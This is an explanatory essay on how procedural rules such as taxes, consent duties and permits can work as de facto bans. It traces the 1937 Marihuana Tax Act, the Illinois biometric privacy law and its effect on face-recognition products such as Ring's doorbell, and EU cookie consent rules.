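# Procedural requirements that act as bans in technology regulation

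## What a procedural requirement is and how it can act as a ban

A procedural requirement is a rule that allows an activity only if certain steps come first, such as giving notice, getting consent or winning approval. Most such rules only add work, but some stop the activity altogether. A de facto ban is a rule that forbids nothing in its text but leaves all or nearly all of those it covers no workable way to carry on the activity, whereas an open ban forbids the activity in its text. The Marihuana Tax Act, which the US Congress passed in 1937, was a tax on paper but is one of the clearest examples of a de facto ban.

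### The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937

Anyone who dealt in the drug had to register with the tax authorities and pay a yearly fee of $24 for importers and manufacturers, $3 for dealers, and $1 for doctors and growers. For almost every transfer, the buyer had to get an official order form from the tax office that named both parties and the quantity. The buyer also paid a transfer tax of $1 an ounce if registered and $100 an ounce if not.

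The Senate Finance Committee's report recommending the bill, *Marihuana Taxing Bill* (1937), put the street price of a marihuana cigarette at 10 to 25 cents. If an ounce filled sixty cigarettes, it was worth at most $15, but the tax on it was $100. Buying without the required form risked a fine of up to $2,000, up to five years in prison, or both. In an introduction to DRCNet's *Full Text of the Marihuana Tax Act as passed in 1937*, David Solomon remarks that the Act seems to levy a token tax of about a dollar until the reader gets to the penalties.

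The drafters of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 deliberately restricted the drug indirectly. An earlier drug law, the Harrison Narcotic Act, let only registered people obtain order forms. The Treasury's lawyer, Clinton Hester, told Congress that the drafters had avoided copying this because they feared a constitutional challenge. They instead followed the National Firearms Act, which put a $200 tax on each transfer of a covered gun and let anyone pay it. The new bill would likewise permit transfers to anyone, subject to a tax. The Senate committee openly said that one aim was to make the drug "extremely difficult" for illicit users to acquire.

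Hester's testimony is recorded in *Leary v. United States* (1969), in which the U.S. Supreme Court effectively ended the scheme. In December 1965 Timothy Leary, a psychologist famous for promoting psychedelic drugs, set out by car from New York for a holiday in Mexico. Mexican officials apparently turned the party back at Laredo, Texas, and on the American side an inspector found marihuana in the car and in a snuff box that Leary's daughter was carrying. A jury convicted Leary of, among other things, transporting marihuana without paying the transfer tax.

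Leary argued that paying would have forced him to incriminate himself, which the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to do. Possession was apparently a crime in all fifty states. The few people who could lawfully hold the drug, such as doctors and researchers, were almost certain to be registered or exempt from the form. So an unregistered person who asked for a $100 form placed himself in a "selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities", and the tax office had to let state and local police see its copy.

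The government replied that there was no danger, because under its regulations an unregistered applicant could not get a form. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, Leary's lawyer summarised this position by saying that such a person was "absolutely prohibited" from obtaining marihuana. The Court rejected the government's defence because Congress had meant these transfers to be "taxed, not forbidden", and regulations that turned the tax into a prohibition went beyond the statute. The government also conceded that, as far as it knew, no unregistered person had ever tried to pay the tax in advance.

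The privilege against self-incrimination gave Leary a full defence on the tax charge. The U.S. Supreme Court also reversed his second conviction, because it might have rested on a legal presumption that anyone holding marihuana knew it was smuggled. The rest of the Act remained in force for the time being. In *Minor v. United States*, later the same year, the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had sold marihuana without an order form.

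### Four duties

Most procedural requirements impose at least one of four duties, and often several. A disclosure duty requires a firm to tell the public, a customer or an authority something, as when a food maker lists allergens on the packet. A consent duty, also called opt-in, requires it to get a person's agreement before acting, as a surgeon does before operating. An opt-out duty lets it act without asking but requires it to stop if the person objects, as when a shop posts its catalogue to past customers. Prior approval means the activity may start only after an authority approves it, as with a building permit or a new medicine.

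In practice, much depends on the default outcome, meaning what the law does when no answer comes. If a customer doesn't opt out, the catalogue keeps arriving. If a patient doesn't consent, the operation doesn't happen. If a permit office never replies, the house usually stays as it is, though some laws treat long official silence as approval. Disclosure can be a severe requirement even though it looks like the mildest of the four, since nobody has to answer an allergen label. The 1937 order form was a disclosure duty, and it required most unregistered buyers to disclose a crime.

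### When a requirement becomes a ban

Whether a firm carries on under a rule comes down to a sum. Let V be the activity's value to the firm, C the cost of complying, p the chance that a court or agency penalises the firm anyway, and L the penalty. The firm carries on only if

V − C − pL > 0

and the rule is a de facto ban when the left-hand side is negative for nearly everyone covered.

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1974) that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. V should therefore count only the value above the firm's next best option, so a firm may drop an activity that is still profitable. V is also private value, so a negative sum does not show whether society is better off without the activity.

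The result can fall below zero in three ways. In one, nobody can meet the duty, so C is in effect infinite. For example, Illinois's biometric law requires written consent before a company captures a person's face geometry. A shop that points a face-recognition camera at a busy pavement would find it almost impossible to get that consent from everyone who walks past.

A procedural requirement can also act as a ban when the expected liability for a breach exceeds the profit from the activity. Suppose a product feature earns a firm $200,000 a year and costs $50,000 a year to run lawfully. If there is still a one-in-fifty chance each year of a $10 million judgment, the expected liability, pL, is $200,000 a year, and the firm can expect to lose $50,000 a year. It drops the feature, even though it could comply and probably would have.

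On the remaining route, the firm pays C to apply but never gets permission, so it never receives V. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes a clause of this kind in the fiscal 2027 spending bill for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The clause bars the agency from spending money to receive applications to test treatments that deliberately make a heritable genetic change in a human embryo, and no such application may take effect. This is close to an open ban, but it works through the agency's budget and paperwork. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that a New York startup, Origin Genomics, hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Even if the company had excellent evidence, no agency could accept it while the clause is in force.

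It may seem odd that p should stay above zero for a firm that is trying to obey. The usual reason is vague law. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled a firm that must choose how far to take a harmful but useful activity before it knows where a court will draw the line. Call the level of activity x, the firm's benefit B(x), the harm to others H(x), and the chance that the line turns out to lie below x, so that the firm is liable, F(x). If a liable firm pays for the whole harm, its expected gain is

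B(x) − F(x)H(x)

At the level that is best for society, x\*, the slope of that expression is

[1 − F(x\*)]H′(x\*) − F′(x\*)H(x\*)

The first term is the firm's incentive to go too far because it may escape liability. The second is its incentive to be cautious, because doing less makes it slightly less likely to pay full damages. When the second term is larger, firms do less than would be best for everyone.

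In the model, if a liable firm's penalty covers only the harm beyond the legal line, the second term vanishes and no firm is overcautious. If the firm instead pays a fixed sum K for any breach, however slight, the slope at x\* becomes H′(x\*) − K·F′(x\*), so a large enough K always makes firms too cautious. If K is so large that the expected gain is negative at every positive level of activity, the firm chooses no activity.

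In the model, firms weigh a small chance of a large loss at its expected value, but real firms may not. A company whose owners could lose everything may quit well before the sum reaches zero. A company with few assets can ignore most of L, because a court can't collect more than the company has.

The calculation also covers only people who try to obey the law. On the sixty-cigarette assumption, an unregistered buyer who paid the tax in 1937 faced $15 − $100, a loss of $85 even without a penalty. A buyer who skipped the tax faced $15 − pL, where p is the chance of being penalized and L is the loss from the penalty. Counting only the maximum fine of $2,000, skipping the tax was worthwhile if the chance of paying the fine was below about one in 133. Prison was presumably the larger part of the threat, but the arithmetic helps explain why nobody applied for the form and the cigarettes stayed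 on sale.

### Consent as a veto

The standard account of the problem specific to consent duties comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), a law review article on how the law protects a right once it is clear who holds it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the right by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell the right at all, which makes this rule the closest of the three to an open ban.

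Their example of where the property rule fails is a tract of land called Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in equal parcels. A neighbouring town of 100,000 wants it for a park, and each citizen would pay $100, or $10 million in all. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The land is worth $2 million more to the town than to its owners, but the sale may still fail. Each owner can guess that the town would pay more than $8,000 a parcel and hold out for more than $10,000. If enough of them do, the total exceeds what the town will pay. If a public body sets the price instead, the town gets its park.

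The problem quickly gets worse as the number of owners grows. Suppose each owner were 99 per cent likely to accept a fair offer, independently of the rest. The chance that all 1,000 accept would be 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about one in 23,000. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved more generally that where everyone must agree, and each person's valuation is private and independent of the others', the probability of reaching an efficient agreement goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that agreement is efficient.

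The park requires every owner's consent, so a single refusal stops it. A medical study can go ahead without the patients who refuse. In cases like the study, the problem is usually the cost of finding and asking people. Calabresi and Melamed make this point about accidents. If drivers had to buy the right to injure pedestrians by mistake from every pedestrian in advance, the negotiations would often be prohibitively expensive, and society would lose activities worth having. Courts award damages afterwards instead.

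Requiring payment instead of consent has its own difficulties. Calabresi and Melamed concede that an official price may badly underpay an owner who is attached to the land. *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed* (Kennedy and Fisher 2006) traces the argument that followed. A. Mitchell Polinsky objected that if courts misjudge the harm, people will override rights too often or too seldom. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell answered that for harms such as pollution, courts need only get the average right. James Krier and Stewart Schwab doubted that even the average is easy to find. These problems don't make it workable to require consent from a million strangers, but they do mean that replacing consent with payment helps only if the price is sensible. The $100 tax let anybody who paid it go ahead, but it was more than six times what the goods could sell for.

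### Who is banned, and whether anyone meant it

A procedural requirement can act as a ban for some of the people it covers and not for others, and the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 affected different groups to different degrees. For smokers, it was a ban. Hemp growers could continue their trade because the definition of marihuana excluded the plant's mature stalk and its fibre. Birdseed makers could still sell hempseed free of the transfer tax if they sterilised it so that it would not sprout, so for them the Act in effect banned one product design, birdseed containing fertile hempseed.

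A cost that large firms barely notice can shut out small ones, because C is often fixed while V grows with the size of the firm. The bill that reached the Senate committee charged every grower $5 a year. The committee cut this to $1 after hearing that $5 would be a burden for numerous very small hemp producers.

The same hearing shows how a ban can arise by accident. The hemp trade testified on the bill for the first time, and it emerged that middlemen bought seed from growers and resold it. The draft exempted growers and manufacturers from the tax and forms on seed, but not these dealers. Nobody seems to have intended this, and the committee added an exemption. The $100 rate, by contrast, did what its drafters wanted. Legislators can repair an accidental ban by amending the rule, but a deliberate ban in the form of a tax or a permit raises the question of why they did not simply vote for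 a ban.

### Questions to put to any rule

The order matters, because an early answer can settle the case.

1. Can the people it covers meet the duty at all, and at what cost? What do they owe if they fail, and how likely is a penalty when they have tried?
2. If the rule requires them to ask someone, what will that person probably answer?
3. How many people must they ask, and does one refusal stop everything or only remove one person?
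4. Who must prove what, and who loses if the evidence is missing?
5. What happens if nobody replies, or if an authority issues a warning and never reaches a decision?
6. For whom is V − C − pL negative: everyone, makers of one design, or small firms?
7. Who will carry on outside the rule, and who will give up something lawful out of fear?
8. Did the lawmakers intend the result, and did they have the authority to bring it about this way?

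## Check whether the duty can be met, and at what cost (face recognition)

The first thing to check about a procedural requirement is whether the people it covers can comply, and at what cost. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, is a good test case because its short list of duties is easy to meet for some products and impossible for others. It covers body measurements that a computer can use to recognise someone, such as fingerprints, voiceprints, iris scans and scans of face geometry.

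### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) applies to any "private entity", which includes companies and individuals but not government bodies. An entity that holds biometric data must publish a written policy with a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last dealings with the person. Before collecting data, an entity must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long it will keep the data, and then get a written release (informed written consent). An electronic signature is enough, and an employer may make signing a condition of the job.

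The Act therefore combines disclosure duties with a consent duty. It also openly bans companies from selling or otherwise profiting from a person's biometric data, even with that person's consent. The Act's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, so a camera that only records visitors needs no release, but the duty begins once software measures their faces.

The law grew out of the failure of a California company that was promoting a system in Illinois in 2008 that let shoppers pay for groceries with a fingerprint. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, the company declared bankruptcy soon after shoppers signed up, and court filings revealed a plan to sell its assets, including the fingerprint database. The Illinois chapter of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sponsored the bill that became the Act, and the database was destroyed instead of sold.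 "We aren't trying to ban technology," the chapter's spokesman, Ed Yohnka, told Reuters. He said the aim was to put protections in place and obtain consent.

The legislature's findings fit that account. Legislators noted that someone can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint, and that distrust was already discouraging people from paying by fingerprint. They seem to have had in mind a shopper at a till, for whom the duty is easy to meet because the shopper can read and sign a notice.

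### A phone and a doorbell

For a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face, the seller needs agreement from one person, the owner, and can ask on the phone's screen. Complying only adds a page of text to set-up.

The seller may not need that page if the face data never leaves the phone. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed claims over the fingerprint and face features on Apple devices, reasoning that users capture their own data and the device is only their tool. Federal judges disagreed about related products. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021), a judge let a claim proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Apple's Photos app made faceprints that users could neither delete nor prevent. In *Bhavilai v. Microsoft* (2024), another judge held that controlling face-scanning software is different from controlling the scans. WLF (2026), a free-market legal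 foundation in Washington, published an account of this split by four lawyers at Mayer Brown, who write from the defendants' side.

In *G.T. v. Samsung* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that the Act applies to a company only if the company has some control over the data. This settled the question for federal courts in the state. Samsung's Gallery app scans the photographs saved on a phone, makes a numerical template of each face and groups the pictures by person. The plaintiffs lost because they had alleged nothing to suggest that Samsung could see, change or use the templates.

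People's photographs include many friends and strangers who never signed a consent form, so the ruling affects far more people than owners who unlock their own phones. A manufacturer can avoid the consent duty by designing the product so that the company never holds the data. The duty might then pass to the phone's owner, since a "private entity" can be an individual, though few people are likely to sue a friend over a photo album.

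Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, runs its face recognition in the cloud and not on the device, as it confirmed in written answers published by the digital-rights group EFF. According to Ring's *Familiar Faces* help page, the camera adds each face it sees clearly to a library, where the owner can name up to 50 people. When a named person returns, the owner's phone shows "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". An unnamed face stays in the library for 30 days after the camera last recognised it. The profiles are also stored in Amazon's cloud, and the feature does not work with Ring's end-to-end encryption. Samsung's defence is therefore not available to Amazon as the product stands.

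Asking only the owner's friends for consent would not solve the problem, because the system has to measure a face before it can tell that the face is not Chris's. EFF says the system would also scan postal workers, political canvassers, children selling cookies and perhaps people on the pavement. These people have no Ring account and no screen on which to give consent. EFF says Amazon could not possibly get consent from all of them, which seems right. A sign on the gate could give them the written notice, but it could not collect the required signatures.

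Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked how Ring would obtain informed consent from passers-by and delivery workers. Amazon (2025) replied that customers agree to use its products lawfully, and that the app reminds them they may need consent. This leaves the task to householders, who would have to get a consent form from every courier before the courier came within the camera's range. Even then, the consent would cover a camera feature, while the Act puts the duty on whoever obtains the data, which includes Amazon. In V − C − pL, C is effectively infinite for this design.

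### Products that companies kept out

Companies have kept several face products out of Illinois, for reasons that seem to differ. In 2018 Google's Arts & Culture app offered a feature that matched a user's selfie to a similar face in a painting, but Google turned the feature off in Illinois and Texas. The law firm Proskauer pointed out that the app already asked users for consent and told them it did not store the selfie. The firm was not sure that this met every requirement of the two states' laws, but at least some of the basic ones seemed to be met.

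So Google, unlike Ring, could probably have met the duty at modest cost. It was more likely worried about the expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by the amount. Courts had not settled whether a template made from a photograph counted as a biometric identifier, and Google was already defending a class action over face grouping in Google Photos. It left the selfie feature on in Washington state, which had passed a biometric law with lighter requirements the year before.

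Meta did something similar in 2022, when it turned off avatars and photo filters on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger for users in Illinois and Texas. According to *Proposed BIPA settlement halts Clearview AI's sales*, a news digest from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Meta called the step temporary and said it was working on an opt-in screen explaining that the features were not face recognition. Meta therefore presumably thought it could meet the duty.

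*Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (Yew and Xiang, 2022) describes two more withdrawals. Google's Nest cameras do not offer their familiar-face feature in Illinois, and Sony does not sell its robot dog, Aibo, to customers there. (Xiang worked for Sony's AI division.) A customer asked on Google's forum why the Nest feature was missing (Tsiz, 2023). The reply was that state legislation might affect its use in Illinois and "we've disabled it as a precaution".

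Ring's facial recognition feature began reaching American customers in December 2025 (Jungco, 2025, *Amazon's Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions*). Ring has kept it out of Illinois, Texas, Quebec and Portland, Oregon, "due to specific legislation", according to its help page.

Withdrawals like these are weak evidence of what a law makes impossible, because a company gives up little by leaving one state out of a novelty and may have more than one reason to do so. Proskauer wondered whether Google was hinting to state legislators that strict laws would deprive their residents of new technology, but nobody outside Google can tell whether it was.

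Ring, Nest and Wyze all withhold face recognition in Illinois, which suggests that the Act is close to a de facto ban on cloud-connected doorbells that recognise faces. Wyze, which makes cheap home cameras, does offer the feature in Texas with limited functions, so Ring's decision not to offer it there seems to be partly a business choice.

### Portland's open ban and the Clearview settlement

Portland's city council voted for an open ban on private companies' use of face recognition, starting in 2021. A lawyer told Reader's Digest that the ban applies in "places of public accommodation", such as shops. A shopkeeper can tell in about a minute whether it applies to him, and at least one Portland store dropped its system after the vote.

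That store's supplier was Blue Line Technology, a St. Louis company founded by former and serving police officers. Its system keeps a shop's door locked until a camera has compared the customer's face with photographs of people convicted of crimes at the store. Reuters watched it working at a petrol station in Missouri, a few miles from the Illinois border. An Illinois shop would need a signed release from every customer before the scan. Regular customers might sign, but the robbers the system is meant to keep out would not. For this product, the Illinois consent duty therefore has the same effect as the Portland ban.

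A consent requirement and an open ban have different effects when customers agree to be scanned. A gym in Illinois can let members in by face scan if they sign a form, but Portland's rule apparently prohibits this even with a signature. The open ban is simpler and blunter. Companies can also read an open ban too broadly. Ring excluded Portland, although a private porch does not look much like a place of public accommodation.

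The Illinois Act came close to an open ban in the case of Clearview AI. Clearview gathered photographs of faces from across the internet and sold a search tool that matched a picture of a stranger against them. The ACLU sued under the Act. As Yew and Xiang note, the court observed that the Act did not stop Clearview from collecting public photographs. Clearview needed consent to measure the faces in them, but it had no relationship with those people and no realistic way to reach them.

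In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most businesses in the United States. The ACLU, which was not trying to ban technology, had used a consent duty to end one line of Clearview's business. This is consistent if the ACLU's real demand was consent, but for a company whose product consists of strangers' faces, requiring consent amounts to a ban.

Paying such people instead of asking them is also complicated. In July 2026, a Seventh Circuit panel threw out a nationwide settlement in a separate case under the Act against the creator of a massive photo database. According to Mealey's *AI Privacy Settlement Vacated, Remanded For Lack Of Separate Class Counsel* (2026), the fund gave larger shares to groups from four states, and the rest of the class had no lawyer of its own when the shares were set.

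### What a breach costs

The Illinois Act gives affected people a private right of action, meaning that they can sue over a breach themselves. It also sets statutory damages of $1,000 for each negligent breach and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, which the company owes even if the plaintiff doesn't prove any loss. A winning plaintiff can also recover lawyers' fees.

For years hardly anyone used the law. Then the Illinois Supreme Court increased the potential liability for a breach in a series of rulings. Lindsay, Fisher and Addison (2024), lawyers at Taft, a firm that advises businesses on the Act, describe these rulings with some alarm in *BIPA 007*. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), over fingerprint scanners at an amusement park, the court held that people could claim the fixed sum without showing any harm beyond the breach itself. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* (2023),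 it gave them five years to sue. Later that year, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, it held that a separate claim arises with every scan.

The hamburger chain White Castle had required staff to scan a finger to see their payslips and use work computers since 2004. The 2008 Act required consent for this, but the company did not ask the plaintiff for it until 2018. White Castle told the court that damages for as many as 9,500 workers might exceed $17 billion, according to Business Law Today's *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*. That is about $1.8 million a worker, or roughly 1,800 breaches each at the lower rate. The company gave this estimate to persuade the judges that the reading was absurd, and no court awarded it. The majority was not persuaded. It considered the size of the awards a matter for the legislature and asked it to make its intention clear, according to Taft's *Illinois Supreme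 Court Calls Upon the Legislature To Fix BIPA*.

Unlike Ring, White Castle could easily have met the duty, with one form per employee. It incurred its liability by neglecting to do so.

The legislature answered in August 2024. Under the amended Act, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, worth "at most, one recovery". To see how much this changed, imagine an employer with 1,000 staff who each scan a finger twice a day, 200 days a year, without having signed a release:

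| Basis for damages | Breaches in a year | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan (*Cothron*) | 400,000 | $400 million | $2 billion |
| Every person (since August 2024) | 1,000 | $1 million | $5 million |

The per-scan total also grows each year up to the five-year limit, while the per-person total grows only when new staff arrive.

The change mattered for careful employers too. Suppose the same company collects releases from nearly everyone but misses ten temporary workers, and that the fingerprint clock saves it $100,000 a year after the cost of the paperwork. The ten missing releases expose it to $4 million in liability, or forty years of savings, if violations are counted per scan, but only $10,000 if they are counted per person. Under the old reading, a prudent manager might have gone back to punch cards even though she could meet the duty almost perfectly.

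Contractors add to the risk. BNSF, a railway, argued that an outside firm ran the fingerprint gates at its Illinois yards, but the court held that BNSF could be liable for its agent's actions. A jury then found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver, which came to $228 million at $5,000 each. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for less.

Defendants have generally paid far less than the theoretical maximum. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over a feature that suggested names for the faces in users' photographs, and shut the feature down. Although the settlement is one of the largest over privacy in American history, each of about 1.6 million claimants received at least $345, roughly a third of the statutory minimum. Yew and Xiang note that the company later deleted more than a billion face templates.

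### Fewer lawsuits, and who counts them

Lawsuit filings under the Act fell 65 per cent, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025. The law firm Duane Morris compiled the figures and attributed the decline to the amendment. They appear in *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*, an article in TMA News, which is published by a manufacturers' association that had lobbied for the amendment.

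The explanation is plausible, since a lawyer who works for a share of the damages has much less reason to take a case when those damages have shrunk by a factor of 400. But after years of publicity, employers had also had time to get their forms signed, and a company with signed forms is a poor target for a lawsuit. The figures alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that in April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the Seventh Circuit applied the one-recovery rule to lawsuits that were already pending when the amendment passed. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court did so because the amendment changed only the remedy and not what counts as a breach.

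The manufacturers' association celebrates a collapse in lawsuits, but Illinois Policy's *Illinois biometric data law a threat to businesses* argues that the limits have not slowed litigation over the same period, citing at least 100 class actions in 2025. Illinois Policy is a free-market group that wants the Act reformed or repealed. Both counts can be true, and each group has picked the reading that suits its campaign.

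Most people who study these lawsuits have a stake in them. The Institute for Legal Reform (2026), which calls the Act a "national posterchild for litigation abuse", is part of the US Chamber of Commerce. Analysis Group (2025), which reviewed more than 900 federal cases, is an economic consulting firm. The lawyers who write explanatory articles mostly defend companies, and the ACLU and EFF campaign on the other side. Reuters, which had no obvious side, reviewed nearly 750 suits filed since 2015 and found widespread evidence that companies had collected biometric data from millions of people without telling them or asking permission. It also found that at least half of the pending suits involved local or regional companies, which supports the Chamber's complaint that the burden does not fall only on technology giants.

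### Why Ring stayed out after the amendment

Ring launched Familiar Faces more than a year after the August 2024 amendment and left Illinois out, so the size of the penalty may not have been the whole problem. The amendment helped employers much more than it would help Ring, probably because it counts penalties per person rather than per scan. An employer scans a small number of people hundreds of times each, so the change greatly reduces its potential penalty. It does much less for a doorbell, which scans an enormous number of people, many of them only once or twice.

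Suppose Ring's cameras scanned one in ten of the state's roughly 12.5 million residents. Damages counted per person would be $1.25 billion if a court found negligence and $6.25 billion if it found recklessness, which Ring would struggle to deny after publicly explaining why it was avoiding the state. Ring would be in breach from the first day because it has no way of getting the releases. A subscription feature in one state is unlikely to earn anything close to those amounts.

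Texas is harder to explain this way, because only the state attorney general, not residents, can sue under its biometric law. The law requires notice and consent, with penalties of up to $25,000 a violation. But the office has enforced it against very similar products. Google paid $1.375 billion to settle a lawsuit alleging, among other things, that its Nest cameras captured "the face geometry of any Texan who happens to come into view". Meta paid $1.4 billion to settle a similar suit over its photo tagging. These suits are a clear warning to any company planning a face-recognising doorbell.

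Ring has been less cautious elsewhere. EFF counts at least 16 states with recent general privacy laws. These laws often require opt-in consent for sensitive data, which usually includes biometrics.

| Place | What the law asks | Who can enforce it | Ring's Familiar Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written notice and signed release | Anyone affected, for a fixed sum | Withheld |
| Texas | Notice and consent | Attorney general, with two settlements above $1 billion | Withheld |
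| Washington | Consent | Individuals, who probably must prove actual damages; the state has never enforced its 2017 biometric law | Available |
| Colorado | Opt-in consent | State authorities | Available |
| Maryland | On EFF's reading, almost no processing of bystanders' faces | State authorities | Available |

A duty that nobody can meet acts as a ban only where someone is likely to enforce it. The Maryland row shows this most clearly. If EFF reads that law correctly, its text is harsher on doorbells than the Illinois Act, which at least permits scanning with a signature, yet Ring launched in Maryland anyway. Washington's example suggests that a private right of action does little without statutory damages, since few people can put a dollar figure on the harm of having a camera measure their face. In Illinois and Texas, enforcers have already obtained very large sums from companies with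 comparable products.

There are other possible explanations. The newer laws have exceptions, and Amazon may believe that these laws put the duty on the householder. Wyze restricts its feature in Colorado, Virginia and Washington, where Ring does not, so two companies selling similar products have read the same laws differently. Five places and one product are also a small sample, although Google made the same distinction among Illinois, Texas and Washington with its art selfies eight years earlier. Amazon has since brought Familiar Faces to the UK, where the app gives owners information about getting explicit consent from visitors.

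Ring's gamble was first tested in June 2026 by a proposed class action over the feature, reported in Hale (2026), *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*. In September, Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reports the company's arguments that the plaintiffs have not shown that a camera processed their own faces, and that they cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that legislators did not authorise. The need for proof makes it hard for strangers to enforce a consent duty, because a person walking past a doorbell usually doesn't know whether it is measuring her face. Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring's new facial recognition feature* reports that privacy groups regard the launch as a test of whether state regulators will enforce existing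 laws.

### Whether anyone can consent to face surveillance

Some critics think the consent duty is the wrong tool even when it works. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that nobody can give valid consent to facial surveillance. One reason is that individuals cannot judge the risk, since someone who signs a release today cannot know who will hold the template in ten years or which other cameras will be able to use it. The other is that individuals cannot waive the whole public's interest in being able to walk through a city without strangers identifying them. Each person who agrees to face recognition makes it more worthwhile to install the cameras that watch those who refused.

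If this is right, legislators should forbid face surveillance openly, as the two authors have urged elsewhere. A consent duty would stop the doorbell for the incidental reason that signatures are hard to collect, and it would allow any system whose operator could demand them. The Illinois Act gives the argument some support, since an employer may require a release as a condition of the job, and a worker who needs the wage is not in a strong position to refuse.

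The argument is less convincing for a phone that unlocks for its owner. She can understand that use well enough and turn it off, and nobody else's face is involved. Selinger and Hartzog extend their doubts to this kind of verification, but more cautiously, as a reason for scepticism about consent. An open ban would have to separate the two uses. Consent duties do that fairly well, though they aren't designed to, because consent tends to be easy to ask for when the use is harmless.

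Industry complains that the law removes useful products, and some of its examples are stronger than others. Losing an art selfie or a doorbell alert that names the visitor is a minor loss. Losing Blue Line's system may be a greater one. Kush Hans, who owns a convenience store in Yakima, Washington, installed it after a masked robber shot and killed a clerk who was his relative, and he told Reuters that there had been no robberies since. One shop with no comparison is weak evidence, but an Illinois shopkeeper can't lawfully try to get the same benefit.

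Yew and Xiang describe how a consent requirement could hinder efforts to protect privacy. Researchers often blur the faces in a collection of photographs to protect the people in them, and the software that finds the faces may first locate the eyes, nose and mouth. If a court treated those points as a scan of face geometry, researchers could need a stranger's written consent to blur her face. IBM had a related problem when it released a set of a million face images meant to help make face recognition fairer. People in the pictures sued over the measurements of their faces, and the court let their consent claim go forward although IBM had no relationship with them.

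These cases arise because the Act, as Yew and Xiang observe, regulates the data regardless of how it is used. Its effect on a product therefore depends on how easily the company can reach the people whose faces it measures, which is only loosely related to how much harm the product does. For example, a shop needs a masked man's signature before it can check his face at the door against a list of past robbers, but a warehouse may dismiss a packer who refuses to sign.

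## Predict how people will answer when asked (cookies and app tracking)

In Illinois, Ring had no way to get consent from the strangers who walked past its doorbells, so the consent requirement kept the product out of the state. A website can ask everyone it tracks, because they are all looking at a screen, and one visitor's refusal doesn't stop it from tracking the others. Firms could therefore comply with the European Union's consent requirement for online tracking, and its effect depended on how people answered. Their answers varied greatly depending on who wrote the question.

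### The European rule and the pre-ticked box

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser so that the site, or an advertising company whose code runs there, can recognise the browser later. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive covers cookies and anything else that a firm stores on a person's device or reads from it. The 2002 version gave users a right to refuse, and a 2009 amendment required firms to get consent instead, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*. The article exempts storage that is technically needed to transmit a message or strictly necessary for a service the user has requested, such as a shopping basket.

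The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and requires consent to be informed, specific, unambiguous and freely given. *Consent as a Free Pass* (Bietti, 2020) quotes the law's conditions for consent. The firm must be able to prove that a person agreed, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. In judging whether consent was free, a court must give great weight to whether the firm made a service conditional on data it did not need.

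The leading case on how websites may ask for consent to cookies concerned Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery in Germany in 2013. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box that let an analytics firm place cookies on the entrant's device. A federation of consumer organisations sued, and in October 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a box the user must untick does not produce consent. A visitor who does nothing is therefore treated as having refused. Consent takes an active step, because nobody can tell whether a person who left the tick in place had read the words beside it.

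### How the form of the question sets the answer

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie notice on a German website in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. One comparison used a notice that listed categories of cookies with a box beside each. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30 per cent of phone users and 10 per cent of desktop users accepted every third party. When the boxes started empty, fewer than 0.1 per cent did. Both groups were visitors to the same site and were offered the same cookies, so most people who "agreed" to the ticked version had just pressed the confirm button and moved on.

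People accepted more often when shown simple accept and decline buttons than when shown a list of categories or companies. So a regulator who requires more detail to help people make an informed choice will probably also get more refusals.

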